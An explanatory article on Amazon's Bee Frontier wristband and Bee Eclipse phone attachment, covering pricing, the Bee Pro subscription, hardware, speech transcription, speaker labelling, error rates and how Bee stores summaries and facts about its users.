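# Amazon's Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse: hardware and features

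## What Amazon announced and what it costs

Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse are small Amazon devices with microphones that pick up conversation so that software can turn it into written notes. The user wears Frontier on the wrist, like a fitness band, or clips it to clothing. Eclipse is about the size of a credit card and attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. Notes from both appear in the Bee app. Amazon announced both devices on October 15, 2026, a little over a year after it agreed to buy the startup behind the first Bee device.

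Amazon (2026) calls Bee "personal AI" and presents it as a remedy for forgetting, such as losing track of the date and time of plans just made with a friend. A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon launches two new portable AI listening devices* (2026), more bluntly described devices for "listening to and recording people's information throughout the day". Amazon says Bee processes audio in real time and then deletes it, but the same announcement refers to asking the other people on a call for permission "each time a recording is started". In practice, a recording is a period in which the microphone is on and Bee converts speech to text, which is kept after the audio is deleted.

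Each device has a button that turns the microphone on and off, and a light that shows when the microphone is on. The devices therefore don't have to listen all day, although *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say* (Romero, 2026) calls Eclipse "always-listening".

Bee's basic output is a summary, a short account of one conversation. In Amazon's example for Eclipse, the summary of a phone call with relatives about a holiday records the preferred arrival times and favourite restaurants. Bee also lists tasks mentioned in conversation and compiles a "daily memory", an account of the whole day. Templates adapt summaries to settings such as lectures or brainstorms. Bee also recommends goals and actions based on recurring themes.

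Users can link Bee to outside services, or connected apps. With Gmail, Google Calendar or Microsoft Outlook linked, Bee can draft a follow-up email or create a calendar invite from what people said in a meeting. This launch adds connections to Alexa+, Amazon's AI voice assistant, and to Amazon.com. Users can ask Alexa+ aloud for a meeting summary or a list of to-dos, and the Amazon.com homepage can show product recommendations based on things they mention in conversation. AI transcription devices are already abundant, as Rao points out in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (2026), and Amazon hopes that these links to its own services will persuade people to try its version.

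### From microphone to app

Suppose a colleague tells the wearer over lunch, "I'll send you the draft by Thursday." The microphones pick up the sound, and speech-recognition software converts it into words. Software also divides the conversation into utterances, each a stretch of speech by one person, and gives each a speaker label such as "Speaker 1". The labelled and timed text is the transcript. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then uses the transcript to write the summary, which the app shows.

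A mistake early in this chain tends to affect the later steps. If the speech recognition produces "Tuesday" for "Thursday", the summary and any calendar invite will probably have the wrong day too, unless something else in the conversation reveals the error. Speaker labels matter just as much for to-dos. If the system swaps the two labels at lunch, the colleague's promise becomes a task for the wearer.

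The device does little of this work. When Android Authority looked at the first Bee band, the Pioneer, at the CES electronics show in January 2025, the wearer's phone transcribed the audio in real time and a group of language models then worked on the text. Bee did not list them all but said they included its own model and models from OpenAI and Google. For Frontier and Eclipse, Amazon relies on Bee Private Compute, its name for the protected cloud environment where Bee processes conversations.

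### The startup and the acquisition

When Amazon moved to acquire Bee, LinkedIn listed between two and ten employees at the San Francisco company, which had raised $7 million the year before to develop its wristband, according to Shibu (2025) in *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup*. The wristband, called the Pioneer, cost about $50, plus a subscription of $19 a month. It had one button and no display, and it could handle 40 languages. Demand had exceeded supply, and shipments were due to resume in September 2025, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Buying Startup Bee, Maker of the Pioneer AI Bracelet*.

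Amazon confirmed on July 22, 2025 that it planned to acquire Bee. The deal had not closed yet, but Amazon had already offered jobs to Bee's employees. Neither company disclosed the terms.

Amazon began selling an earlier wristband, the Halo, in 2020. It tracked activity, sleep and body fat, and Amazon discontinued the line in 2023 as part of wider cost-cutting. Frontier looks similar when worn but has no health tracking of its own. The market had also changed since the Halo. Shibu discusses the purchase alongside OpenAI's $6.5 billion acquisition of the hardware startup io in May 2025 and the smart glasses that Apple and Google were developing to compete with Meta's.

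Amazon completed its acquisition of Bee before the end of 2025. In an early 2026 update, Amazon wrote that Bee had shipped several major features since joining, including Voice Notes, which lets users capture passing thoughts. Frontier and Eclipse are the first new Bee hardware under Amazon's ownership.

### Prices and availability

Frontier went on sale on the day of the announcement for $74.99, which is $25 more than the Pioneer. Amazon priced Eclipse at $99.99 and described it as "available soon". iClarified's *Amazon Unveils Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse AI Devices Starting at $74.99* (2026) gives the same two prices. Four days after the launch, Eclipse still had no release date, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026). It is unclear whether Eclipse has gone on sale since then.

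Sales are certain only in the United States, where Amazon sells Frontier through Amazon.com, priced in dollars. ケータイ Watch's *米アマゾン、AIデバイス「Bee Frontier」「Bee Eclipse」を発表 会話の要約や分析・Alexa+連携* (2026) converted the starting price to about 12,000 yen but said Amazon had disclosed nothing about a release in Japan.

### The free plan and Bee Pro

The purchase price covers only some of the features Amazon advertises. The rest require Bee Pro, a subscription that costs $11.99 a month, with the first month free for new customers. EconoTimes also lists a yearly price of $99.99. The table combines descriptions of the two plans from EconoTimes and Rao.

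| | Free plan | Bee Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing beyond the device | $11.99 a month or $99.99 a year, after a free first month |
| Conversation summaries | Yes, with 14 days of history | Unlimited |
| Suggested to-dos | No, according to EconoTimes | Yes |
| Daily memories, chat assistant, templates | No | Yes |
| Desktop app | No | Yes |
| Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook, Alexa+, Amazon.com | No | Yes |

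The row on to-dos is the least certain, and it matters most to a buyer because Amazon promises summaries and to-dos together in its announcement. EconoTimes reports that suggested tasks require Pro, while Rao does not mention them under either plan. Bee's web page *Your personal wearable AI* puts the app connections behind Pro but does not say which plan includes to-dos from conversations. Some to-do features therefore require Pro, because the follow-ups that Bee suggests from a user's email depend on the mail connection, and hearing the list from Alexa depends on the Alexa one. EconoTimes is probably right about the rest, but it is a single report. A buyer who wants Frontier mainly for its to-dos is safer assuming that they will cost extra after the first month.

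The 14-day limit is also vague. Rao writes of 14 days of "memory" and EconoTimes of 14 days of history, but neither explains whether Bee deletes older summaries or hides them until the user pays. Either way, two weeks is enough for someone who checks each evening what they agreed to that day, but too short for someone who wants to look up what a doctor said months earlier.

People who bought a Pioneer before October 15, 2026 get better terms. In its FAQ on joining Amazon, Bee promises that they will keep their existing features for free. New features such as the desktop app go into Bee Pro, which these owners can buy. The promise seems inconsistent with the $19 monthly fee that Shibu and ETCentric reported in 2025. Bee must have dropped that fee by the launch, though it is not clear when.

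A subscription makes commercial sense for a product like this because processing each conversation with language models costs money, for as long as the customer keeps the device. According to EconoTimes, Bee says the subscription revenue helps pay for the AI services behind the Pro features.

The subscription soon costs more than the hardware. With the first month free, a customer on the monthly plan makes eleven payments totaling $131.89 in the first year, which brings the pre-tax cost to $206.88 with Frontier and $231.88 with Eclipse. Buying the yearly plan when the free month ends lowers those totals to $174.98 and $199.98. In the second year, the monthly plan costs $143.88, nearly twice the price of a Frontier. Bee was more expensive at 2025 list prices, when a Pioneer and twelve months of subscription came to about $278.

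## The hardware of Frontier and Eclipse

Frontier has two microphones, a button, a light and a battery. Users wear it on the wrist or clip it to clothing. The wristband is made of silicone that Amazon describes as "ultra-soft", and the device comes in Lavender, Sage and Onyx. It charges through a USB-C port. It has no display, and Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, found no speaker on the one he bought, so Bee's output appears in the app.

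Frontier doesn't track health, so another device has to take any measurements that Bee imports through HealthKit, Apple's system for sharing health data between iPhone apps.

The first Bee prototype had a camera, which co-founder Maria Zollo said was too expensive for a startup, according to The Star's *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026). The Pioneer went on sale without one, and Amazon lists no camera on Frontier or Eclipse.

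### Water and dust

Amazon gives Frontier an IP67 rating and calls it "water resistance", though the rating also covers dust. Each digit refers to a separate test in the international standard IEC 60529. The 6, the top grade for solids, means that no dust gets inside during hours in a chamber of circulating powder. The 7 means that the device can spend 30 minutes under a metre of water without letting in enough to do harm. Microphones make a device harder to seal because they need an opening for sound, which manufacturers usually cover with a thin membrane that lets sound through and keeps liquid out.

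The water test uses a new device in still, fresh water. It doesn't cover soap, salt, hot water or strong jets, and seals weaken with age. Rain, hand-washing or a short drop into a sink should be harmless, but a daily shower goes beyond what the rating certifies. Bee told Pioneer owners not to swim or shower with that device. Amazon's announcement includes no similar advice for Frontier, so owners would be sensible to follow the Pioneer advice until Amazon provides its own.

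Eclipse probably has no IP67 rating. Tech Stories Online's *Bee Frontier AI Wearable and Bee Eclipse Phone Attachment Listed on Amazon* (2026) reproduces the titles of Amazon's product listings, and only the Frontier titles include "IP67 Rated". Amazon's announcement also mentions the rating only for Frontier.

### How two microphones help with noise

Amazon writes that Frontier's two microphones and "advanced noise filtering" let it take note of what matters and ignore what doesn't, even in a crowded restaurant. The microphones and filtering can make a voice clearer over background noise, but the language model has to pick out which parts of the conversation matter.

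The first job is easier with two microphones because sound usually reaches them at slightly different times. If they were two centimetres apart (Amazon doesn't give the real distance), a voice in line with both would reach the second about 58 millionths of a second after the first, since sound travels at about 343 metres a second. A voice from directly to the side would reach both at the same time. Software can measure the delay to estimate the voice's rough direction.

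One way to use the delay is to shift one signal so that the two copies of the voice line up, then add them. This doubles the voice's amplitude and so quadruples its power. Noise that is unrelated at the two microphones, such as wind turbulence or electronic hiss, doesn't line up and only doubles in power. The ratio of voice power to noise power therefore doubles, a modest gain of 3 decibels. The gain would be smaller against restaurant noise on a device this size, because a 1,000-hertz tone has a wavelength of about 34 centimetres and reaches two microphones a couple of centimetres apart in almost the same form.

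Subtracting one microphone's signal from the other can work better there. Sound from directly behind reaches the rear microphone 58 millionths of a second before the front one. If the software delays the rear signal by that amount and subtracts it from the front signal, sound from directly behind cancels out, but sound from the front doesn't. In a real room the cancellation is only partial, because echoes bring the noise back from other directions.

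These are textbook methods, and Amazon doesn't explain which of them, if any, Frontier uses. The task is also harder for Frontier than for a headset, which can focus on its wearer's mouth and suppress everything else. Frontier also has to pick up the person across the table, and its microphones move with the wearer's arm. Neither method would work if two people talked at once from the same direction. Only testing can show how accurate the transcripts are in a noisy place.

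### What changed from the Pioneer

Frontier's published specifications are much the same as those of the earlier Pioneer. Both devices have two microphones with noise filtering, one button, a light, a USB-C port, a wristband and a clip, and Bee lists a battery life of seven days for each. Romero calls Frontier "not dissimilar" to the first Bee.

The clearest improvement is the IP67 rating. Bee described the Pioneer as water-resistant, fit for light exposure but never for submersion. The colours are also new. The Pioneer came with one yellow and one black band, whereas Frontier buyers choose one of three colours. Amazon may also have changed parts it hasn't described, such as the microphones or the chip.

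Amazon makes more modest claims about how Frontier handles noise than Bee made for the Pioneer as a startup. Bee advertised "perfect understanding" even on a busy construction site, while Amazon's examples are a restaurant and an open office. This is probably because Amazon is more careful about its claims, not because Frontier's microphones are worse.

Pioneer owners can get the new software features through Bee Pro, so they have little reason to replace a working device unless they want the water protection.

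### Eclipse and the phones it fits

Eclipse is about the size of a credit card, which would make its face roughly 86 by 54 millimetres. Amazon calls it slim and lightweight but does not give its thickness. It is almost certainly thicker than a card, because it charges through USB-C, and a USB-C plug is about 2.4 millimetres thick, around three times as thick as a bank card. It comes in Silver, Midnight, Honey and Blush.

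Eclipse is for phones with MagSafe or Qi2, according to Romero. Amazon's announcement doesn't list compatible phones, and Rao mentions only "supported phones". MagSafe is Apple's wireless charging system, which uses a ring of magnets in the back of an iPhone to hold a charger in place. The ring will also hold nearly any accessory whose magnets line up with it, according to Tom's Guide's *What is Apple MagSafe, and which iPhones support it?*. Qi2 is a charging standard that uses the same arrangement of magnets and is open to other phone makers.

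The accessory maker Belkin lists the iPhone 12 and later and Google's Pixel 10 series as compatible with one of its own magnetic mounts. Eclipse should attach directly to the same phones, with exceptions such as the iPhone 16e, which has no magnet ring. Some phones with a Qi2 label, such as Samsung's Galaxy S25, work with Qi2 accessories only in a magnetic case.

A phone with built-in magnets doesn't need an extra ring, but Xebec's *What phones are compatible with the Phone Charger & Mount?* warns iPhone owners that a case without MagSafe support may block the magnetic hold. The warning is about Xebec's own charger, but the same physics applies to Eclipse, so a magnetic case is the safer choice for anyone who keeps their phone in one.

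Phones without magnets can take a stick-on ring, such as the one in the kit on Goodbuyz's *Scosche* help page for magnetic mounts. A ring like that would probably hold Eclipse too, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this in its announcement or mentioned that a ring comes in the box.

The phone also has to run the Bee app, so a Pixel 10 could hold the device firmly and still offer fewer features than an iPhone. On its sales page for the Pioneer, Bee described the Android app as an early-access build with a few core features that it was "not actively" supporting. It is unclear how far this had changed by the launch of Eclipse.

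Eclipse also sits where a wireless charger would go. Amazon doesn't mention charging a phone through it, so owners will probably have to take it off or plug in a cable.

### Both sides of a phone call

Amazon gives a phone call as its example for Eclipse, but calls are hard to record from the back of a phone. Eclipse can pick up the user's voice through the air, but it might pick up the other person only faintly, because that voice plays quietly from the earpiece on the front of the phone, against the user's ear. The Bee app can't take the sound from inside the phone instead, because Apple and Google largely block other companies' apps from accessing call audio.

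The usual way to record both sides of a phone call is to put it on speakerphone, so that an ordinary microphone can pick up both voices. This needs no special hardware, but background noise gets into the recording, and people nearby can hear the call, so few users would do it on a train.

The alternative is a vibration sensor pressed against the back of the phone. The earpiece shakes the phone slightly as it produces sound, and the sensor can turn that movement into an electrical signal. A normal microphone captures the user's half of the conversation. Plaud, a company that makes AI recorders, uses such a sensor in its Note, which is also card-sized and attaches magnetically to a phone. The user can hold the phone to the ear as usual, and room noise hardly affects the other person's half. But vibration carries high frequencies poorly, which dulls consonants such as "s" and "f", and a thick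 or soft case can weaken the signal further.

Neither method captures the other person when the user takes the call through earbuds, because the phone itself then makes no sound.

Amazon didn't state in its announcement which method Eclipse uses. Bee's home page has the line "processes both sides of every call" but doesn't name a device or method. "Every call" fits a vibration sensor better than speakerphone, since people take most calls with the phone at the ear. But this is one line of advertising, and "every" would be an exaggeration with either method, because neither would pick up the other caller through earbuds.

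How Eclipse captures phone calls affects which device is worth buying. If it depends on speakerphone, a Frontier worn on the wrist could pick up the same call for $25 less. If it has a vibration sensor, it can capture calls that Frontier can't. Buyers who want Eclipse mainly for calls may want to find out which method it uses before ordering, or test it with the phone held to the ear while they can still return it.

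### The button, the light and the timer

The only button function Amazon describes for either device is switching the microphone on and off. The Pioneer's button did more, although Bee's pages differ on the details. According to the help pages, a short press started or stopped recording, a long press began a "walk-and-talk mode", and a double press made Bee process the current conversation. According to the sales page, owners could also set the button to record a spoken note when held or to bookmark a conversation when double-pressed. Five quick presses disconnected the device from its phone.

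Frontier may keep some of these functions, but Amazon's announcement doesn't indicate that it does. Siegler describes a single button that turns the device's capabilities on and off, and a wearable that listens to people without them talking to it. Pioneer owners who depend on the double press may want to check whether Frontier supports it before switching.

The Pioneer's light was green during a recording and off otherwise; Amazon doesn't give a colour for the new devices. Amazon writes that Eclipse's light is on "when it's summarizing a conversation". This almost certainly means while Eclipse is picking up speech, since Bee may write the summary after everyone has stopped talking.

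Whether other people can see the light depends on the device's position. A long sleeve can cover Frontier. Eclipse is on the back of the phone, so laying the phone face up on a table would hide the light and could muffle the microphone. Laying it face down would be better for capturing a meeting.

Frontier can also switch itself off after a period of silence that the user chooses. Amazon gives 5 and 15 minutes as examples, and Rao gives 10 and 15. The Pioneer's default was 15 minutes; Frontier's is not stated. Suppose the setting is 15 minutes, and the wearer leaves a meeting at 3:00 and returns to a quiet desk without pressing the button. The microphone turns off at 3:15 if the silence continues. If a colleague stops by at 3:10 to talk about a divorce, the countdown restarts and Bee transcribes that conversation too.

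The timer also depends on what counts as sound. If music restarts the countdown, Frontier could stay on all afternoon in a café. A television could keep it on even if only speech counts. A short setting limits accidental recordings, but after a long quiet spell the microphone may be off when the next conversation begins. The timer is best treated as a backup for when the wearer forgets to press the button. Amazon mentions it only in its description of Frontier, though the sentence refers to "Bee" and may also cover Eclipse.

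### Battery life

Amazon rates Frontier at up to seven days on a charge and Eclipse at more than 21. Rao gives Eclipse's battery life as "up to 21 days", which treats Amazon's minimum as a maximum, and Tech Stories Online reproduces listing titles that include "3-week battery". An owner who runs the battery down each time would charge Frontier about 52 times a year (365 ÷ 7) and Eclipse about 17 times (365 ÷ 21).

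Those numbers depend on the ratings, and Amazon's announcement doesn't define the use behind them, including how long the microphone is on each day. Seven days could mean 168 hours of constant recording, or 28 hours at four hours of conversation a day. Bee came closer to a definition with the Pioneer, for which it claimed "160+ hours", nearly a full week. But that could still mean the device is switched on for 160 hours with the microphone idle for most of them.

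The comparison between the two devices has the same weakness. Rao attributes Eclipse's longer battery life to its larger size, and a bigger battery is very likely part of the reason. Amazon may also have assumed lighter use for Eclipse, which people turn on for calls, than for Frontier, which they wear all day. If it assumed the same use for both, the three-to-one ratio should roughly hold for everyone. A heavy user who gets three and a half days from Frontier would then get about ten and a half from Eclipse, or about 104 charges a year for Frontier and 35 for Eclipse.

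### The three devices compared

| | Pioneer | Frontier | Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Wrist or clothing | Wrist or clothing | Back of a phone, held by magnets |
| Colours | Yellow and black bands, both in the box | Lavender, Sage, Onyx | Silver, Midnight, Honey, Blush |
| Microphones | Two | Two | Number not stated |
| Button | One, with several functions | One, for the microphone | One, for the microphone |
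| Light | Green while recording | On with the microphone; colour not stated | On with the microphone; colour not stated |
| Display | None | None | None mentioned |
| Water and dust | Water-resistant, not for submersion | IP67 | No rating stated |
| Battery | 7 days ("160+ hours") | Up to 7 days | More than 21 days |
| Charging | USB-C | USB-C | USB-C |
| Switch-off after silence | 15 minutes by default, adjustable | Adjustable, default not stated | Not clear |
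| Dimensions | Not stated | Not stated | About the size of a credit card |
| Weight | Not stated | "Light", no figure | "Lightweight", no figure |

Amazon's announcement also gives no details of storage or radios for Frontier and Eclipse. The Pioneer pairs with a phone, and the new devices presumably do the same over Bluetooth, which typically reaches across a room or two. If a wearer left the phone upstairs and talked in the garden, Frontier would lose the conversation unless it had its own storage. With storage, it could hold the audio until it reconnected, but the audio would then stay on the wearer's wrist for longer than Amazon's phrase "processed in real time then deleted" suggests.

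## How speech becomes a transcript

Frontier and Eclipse pick up speech, and the cloud service that all Bee devices share turns it into text. Bee describes much of this process in its developer documentation and its help pages for the Pioneer. Those pages predate the new devices but are still the best guide, since Amazon writes that Eclipse "works like Bee Frontier" and announced no replacement for the service.

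In an invented example, Maya is wearing a Frontier while she talks to Tom, a colleague, on a Monday morning. She says, "Let's go through the budget Thursday at ten." He answers, "Fine, I'll send you the draft before that."

### From the button to the cloud

Maya presses the button, the light comes on, and the microphones start turning sound into a digital signal. Magid reports in *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear* that the Pioneer sent audio to the phone and then to the cloud, where Bee transcribed it in real time. Android Authority had reported in January 2025 that the phone did the transcription. Magid's account fits the current service better, because Bee's introduction to its command-line tool, a text-based program for developers, says that Bee produces transcripts inside "secure compute units". Bee was also testing a version that did everything on the phone,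 but said on the Pioneer sales page that the models for this were not ready for broad release.

The phone mostly passes the audio along, but it has to run the Bee app to do so. This requirement is less restrictive than it was when Android users had only an early-access build. Bee now lists support for Android 13 or newer in the United States on a help page, with the same core features as on an iPhone.

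Maya can end the recording with a second press or let the silence timer end it. Pioneer owners could set that timer as high as 24 hours. They could also force processing with a double press. If Maya can't do that, Bee presumably waits for some sign that the conversation is over, perhaps a long enough pause, before processing it.

### When the phone is offline or out of range

Bee hasn't said what happens to a conversation if the wearer's phone is in another room or has no signal. Live transcription is impossible in either case, but the device or the phone might store the audio until the connection returns.

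A phone has plenty of room for that, and a wearable can have enough too. Limitless wrote that its AI pendant could store 35 hours of continuous speech while away from the phone. At 16 kilobits a second, a reasonable rate for compressed speech, that takes about 250 megabytes, which is little memory by current standards. Bee could have given Frontier similar storage, but there is no evidence that it did.

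Some of Bee's statements about connections do not apply to recording or transcribing speech. Bee's developer page *Realtime Sync* warns that a computer program following the user's data will not receive events that occur while it is disconnected, but this warning does not cover the wearable. Korshakov (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence*, a conference talk on Bee's cloud, said that the phone need not be online, but he was describing software that carries out tasks for the user in the cloud after Bee already has the text.

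An owner can check in a few minutes whether speech is still transcribed if the phone is offline during a conversation. The test is to turn off the phone's mobile data and Wi-Fi but leave Bluetooth on, talk for a minute, then reconnect and see whether the text appears. Leaving the phone behind during a conversation tests whether speech is transcribed when the phone is out of range.

### Recognising words and speakers

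Bee gives few details of its speech recognition, describing it on its home page only as "advanced". Most current systems work in roughly the same way. They cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 thousandths of a second and measure how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. A neural network then estimates which words best fit the whole sequence. The network also uses context, which is necessary for Tom's sentence because "draft" and "draught" sound identical.

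Working out who is speaking is a separate task called speaker diarisation. Software typically converts each stretch of speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then groups stretches with similar numbers and labels the groups "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. Short replies are harder to match to a speaker because they contain less of the voice: "Fine", for example, lasts perhaps half a second.

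Bee needs a sample of Maya's voice to identify her as Speaker 1, because grouping alone doesn't show who is speaking. Pioneer owners provided a sample during set-up. If the device failed to recognise its owner even in a quiet room, Bee advised owners to retrain it through the app's settings. Amazon wrote in its early 2026 update that there is "no setup, no training", but that was probably loose advertising, since the sales page and the troubleshooting page both describe the voice training.

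Users can also label the other speakers themselves. *Hands-on with Bee, Amazon’s latest AI wearable* reports that on the Pioneer this is done by tapping on a segment of the conversation, which "wasn't immediately obvious". Labeling people the user talks to often is worthwhile if Bee remembers the label next time, but it's unclear whether it does.

Recognising the owner matters more for Bee than for an ordinary meeting recorder. Bee co-founder Ethan Sutin told Magid that summaries focus on what the wearer said and use other people's speech for context. If Bee mistakes Tom for Maya, the wearer, its summary may focus on what he said.

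### What a transcript contains

While Maya and Tom are talking, Bee can send out each utterance as a separate update. According to Bee, the update contains the words, a label such as "speaker_1", and an identifier that ties the utterance to its conversation. Start and end times appear in the files that the command-line tool exports. In a simplified version of that format, with invented times, the conversation would look like this:

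| Speaker label | Text | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker 1 | Let's go through the budget Thursday at ten. | 14:00:05 | 14:00:08 |
| Speaker 2 | Fine, I'll send you the draft before that. | 14:00:09 | 14:00:11 |

Bee exports times in UTC, the international reference time, rather than local time, so a 9 a.m. conversation in New York appears as 14:00 in winter.

The exported file also includes the start and end times of the whole conversation, the type of device, a short and a detailed summary, and any suggested links. It also includes a location, which Bee sends as a separate update with latitude, longitude and sometimes a place name. Bee's sample coordinates have five decimal places, which corresponds to steps of about one metre north to south. This is finer than a phone can usually measure indoors.

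Each conversation also has a processing state. In Bee's examples, a new conversation is marked "processing", and a later update marks it "processed" and has space for a title and short summary. Maya could therefore see some of her words before Bee finishes processing the conversation. Rao reports that users can read transcripts in the mobile and desktop apps.

The sample file marks the transcript as "realtime: false", a setting Bee doesn't explain. Bee may make a quick transcript during the conversation and a better one afterwards, as some transcription services do, because software can use later words to interpret earlier ones. The setting could also mark audio that arrived late from a phone without a signal. In either case, Bee would have to keep some audio for longer than live transcription requires.

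### Counting the errors

Researchers usually measure a transcript against a careful human version, using the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word that nobody said. Maya and Tom each say eight words, 16 in total. Suppose Bee gets Maya's sentence right but writes Tom's as "Fine, and I'll send the draft for that." It has inserted "and", deleted "you" and replaced "before" with "for". Three errors in 16 words give a word error rate of 3 / 16, or about 19%.

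Word error rate counts those three errors equally, although two are harmless. The third is serious because Tom promised the draft before Thursday's meeting, and writing "for" instead of "before" removes the deadline. A transcript with only that error would have a word error rate of 6%, but it would be worse for Maya than one with the two harmless errors, which would have a rate of 12.5%.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when someone wears the device all day. Korshakov estimates that one person captures about ten million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a year, or some 20,000 words a day by the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token. A word error rate of 10% would mean about 2,000 errors a day, most of them minor.

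Overlapping speech produces many such errors. If Tom says "Fine" while Maya is still saying "at ten", the two voices reach the microphones as one combined sound, and the software may keep only the louder voice or produce a word that neither said. Bee's format could represent the overlap because each utterance has its own start and end time, but the software has to separate the voices first.

Swapped speaker labels don't affect the ordinary word error rate. If Bee got all 16 words right but put Maya's label on Tom's sentence, it would still score 0%, even though the transcript would show Maya promising to send the draft.

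The software may also transcribe dialogue from a television, which doesn't belong in the transcript even if every word is correct. This happened to Magid a few times, and Sutin told him that a fix was coming. If a television in the room added 20 words to Maya and Tom's 16, the insertions alone would make the word error rate 125%.

### Accuracy with several people in a room

Bee gives no accuracy figure on its home page, its Pioneer sales page or its help pages. Its closest claim is a promise of "perfect understanding" for the Pioneer, which a help page repeats without the word "perfect". Research on similar tasks gives some idea of the difficulty, though it did not test Bee.

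*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews two rounds of CHiME, a contest for speech researchers. Nine teams submitted 32 systems, which had to transcribe conversations recorded by microphones placed around a room and work out who was speaking. The recordings included dinner parties, interviews and office meetings.

The contest used a stricter version of the word error rate, in which each word has to be under the right speaker and at about the right time. The scoring software tries every way of matching the labels to the real speakers and keeps the best, so it doesn't matter who is called Speaker 1. But if a system gave both sentences in the example to Speaker 1, its error rate would be 100% even with every word correct, because Tom's eight words would count as missing from his part and again as additions to Maya's.

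The best systems had an error rate of around 11% by this measure on the office meetings. Many systems combined several large models, and every team relied on a technique that uses multiple microphones to separate voices. Counting the speakers correctly at the start was especially important because a wrong count led to further errors.

Bee's conditions are harder than those in some ways and easier in others. Frontier has only two microphones, and Amazon promises real-time processing, which leaves less time for heavy computation. But the wearer is usually close to the device, and many conversations involve only two people. Bee should transcribe Maya and Tom in a quiet office more easily than the contest meetings. A dinner for six in a noisy restaurant would probably be harder, even if Amazon's advertising suggests otherwise.

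The review also found that when language models summarised the office meetings, transcripts with error rates above 50% could give summaries about as good as those from the best transcripts. Language models can often work out the meaning from the surrounding words, and part of the reason may also be that the strict measure counts misattributed words twice. The finding favours products like Bee, but it is less reassuring for details such as Tom's deadline, because "I'll send the draft for that" is a sensible sentence and contains no sign of an error.

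### Languages

The company's claim that Bee handles 40 languages dates from the Pioneer. On its sales page, the company writes both "up to 40" and "40", and says Bee can process conversations across several languages "seamlessly". The introduction to the command-line tool gives the number as "40+". Neither page lists the languages.

Frontier and Eclipse probably support the same languages, because the recognition happens in the shared service. Speech recognition tends to be much more accurate in languages with plenty of recorded speech to train on, such as English or Spanish, than in those with little, so a supported language can still produce poor transcripts. Switching languages in mid-sentence, as many bilingual families do, is even harder to transcribe. Anyone buying Frontier for a language other than English should try it within the return period.

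### No audio to check against

Because Bee deletes the audio, Maya can't replay a passage that looks wrong. If the transcript has Tom sending the draft "for that", she has to rely on her memory or ask him. With a recorder that keeps audio, she could tap the sentence and listen. She also can't run the conversation through better software next year, so any mistakes Bee made are likely to stay.

Users may not be able to correct a transcript by hand. Bee's developer page *API* lists requests for editing facts and to-dos, but it lists only ways to read and search conversations. The list is incomplete, and the app may have an editing function that isn't available to developers.

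Uncorrected errors can make a conversation hard to find. If Bee transcribes "budget" as "bucket", a keyword search for "budget" may miss the conversation. Bee also offers a "neural" search. This type of search generally looks for similar meaning instead of exact words, so it might still find the conversation from the mention of a draft and a meeting. If the exact wording of an agreement matters, Maya would do better to ask Tom to confirm it in writing.

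## Summaries, daily memories and stored facts

Few people would want to reread everything they said and heard in a day. Korshakov's estimate of ten million tokens a year works out to roughly 27,400 a day, or about 20,000 English words. Saying that many words takes more than two hours at 150 words a minute. Many other languages need more tokens per word. Korshakov gave the estimate in passing and didn't explain how many hours of recording a day it assumes.

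Bee condenses all this text into summaries, daily memories and facts. A fact is a single statement about the user, such as "Prefers morning meetings". The table is based on Bee's *Full Sync Command*, a developer page about exporting a user's data to files.

| Record | Covers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | One conversation | A short version and a detailed version |
| Daily memory | One day | A short and a detailed summary, email and calendar sections, places, and a list of conversations |
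| Fact | The user | One statement, any tags, the time Bee created it, and its status (confirmed or pending) |

### Summaries and daily memories

The short summary of Maya and Tom's budget exchange could be one line: "Maya and Tom will go through the budget on Thursday at 10, and Tom will send her the draft first." This assumes that Maya has told Bee who Speaker 2 is. The line leaves out nothing important because the conversation was only two sentences long. For a two-hour meeting, the language model has to drop most of what people said.

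The transcript is the only way to check what the model dropped or changed in a summary. Bee's comparison of its two plans lists summaries in both but transcripts only in Bee Pro, so users on the free plan have neither the audio nor a transcript to check a summary against.

Bee's developer pages call the daily memory a "daily summary". The summary includes email and calendar sections only if there is something to put in them, so a user who hasn't linked those services presumably gets a record of conversations and places. Each conversation has a title and its start and end times, and each place has an address or name and its coordinates. Users can also link their photos, which Amazon says adds "a visual layer" to daily memories.

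In Bee's sample file, the record for January 15 has a creation time of 2 a.m. UTC on January 16, so Bee seems to write the daily memory after the day ends. The export tool checks for daily summaries that have changed, so Bee can also revise them later.

It is unclear whether Bee writes the daily memory from the full transcripts or from its existing summaries. Using the summaries would take less computation, but the daily memory would probably repeat any mistakes in them and couldn't include details they left out.

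### Confirmed and pending facts

According to Bee's (2026) instructions for AI agents that use its data, facts cover preferences, relationships, work projects, commitments and personal details. Bee extracts these facts from transcripts automatically, and each new one is pending until the user confirms it.

Some of what Bee stores as facts about a person may be true only briefly. Bee's *Agentic Sync*, another developer page, shows one day of changes from a real account. The confirmed fact is the preference for morning meetings, which might hold for years. One of the pending facts is that a user named Steve "is confused about where current AMIs come from" (an AMI is a template for setting up a virtual server). Steve could have cleared up that confusion the same afternoon, which would make the statement out of date even if Bee had understood him perfectly.

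The example lists three pending facts and then breaks off. If Bee added three a day, a user would have more than a thousand to review in a year. Many people would probably stop reviewing them, and Bee's developer pages don't explain whether pending facts affect the chat assistant's answers or the goals that Bee suggests. The exported file includes pending facts under their own heading, so any AI assistant given the file can read them.

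### Templates, recurring themes and goals

Bee has summary templates for lectures, brainstorms and care plans. In its early 2026 update, Amazon described Bee turning a lecture into a study plan and a client meeting into a salesperson's next steps. It said Bee would choose the structure automatically, but it is unclear whether users can change it. A template is probably a set of extra instructions and headings that the language model receives along with the transcript.

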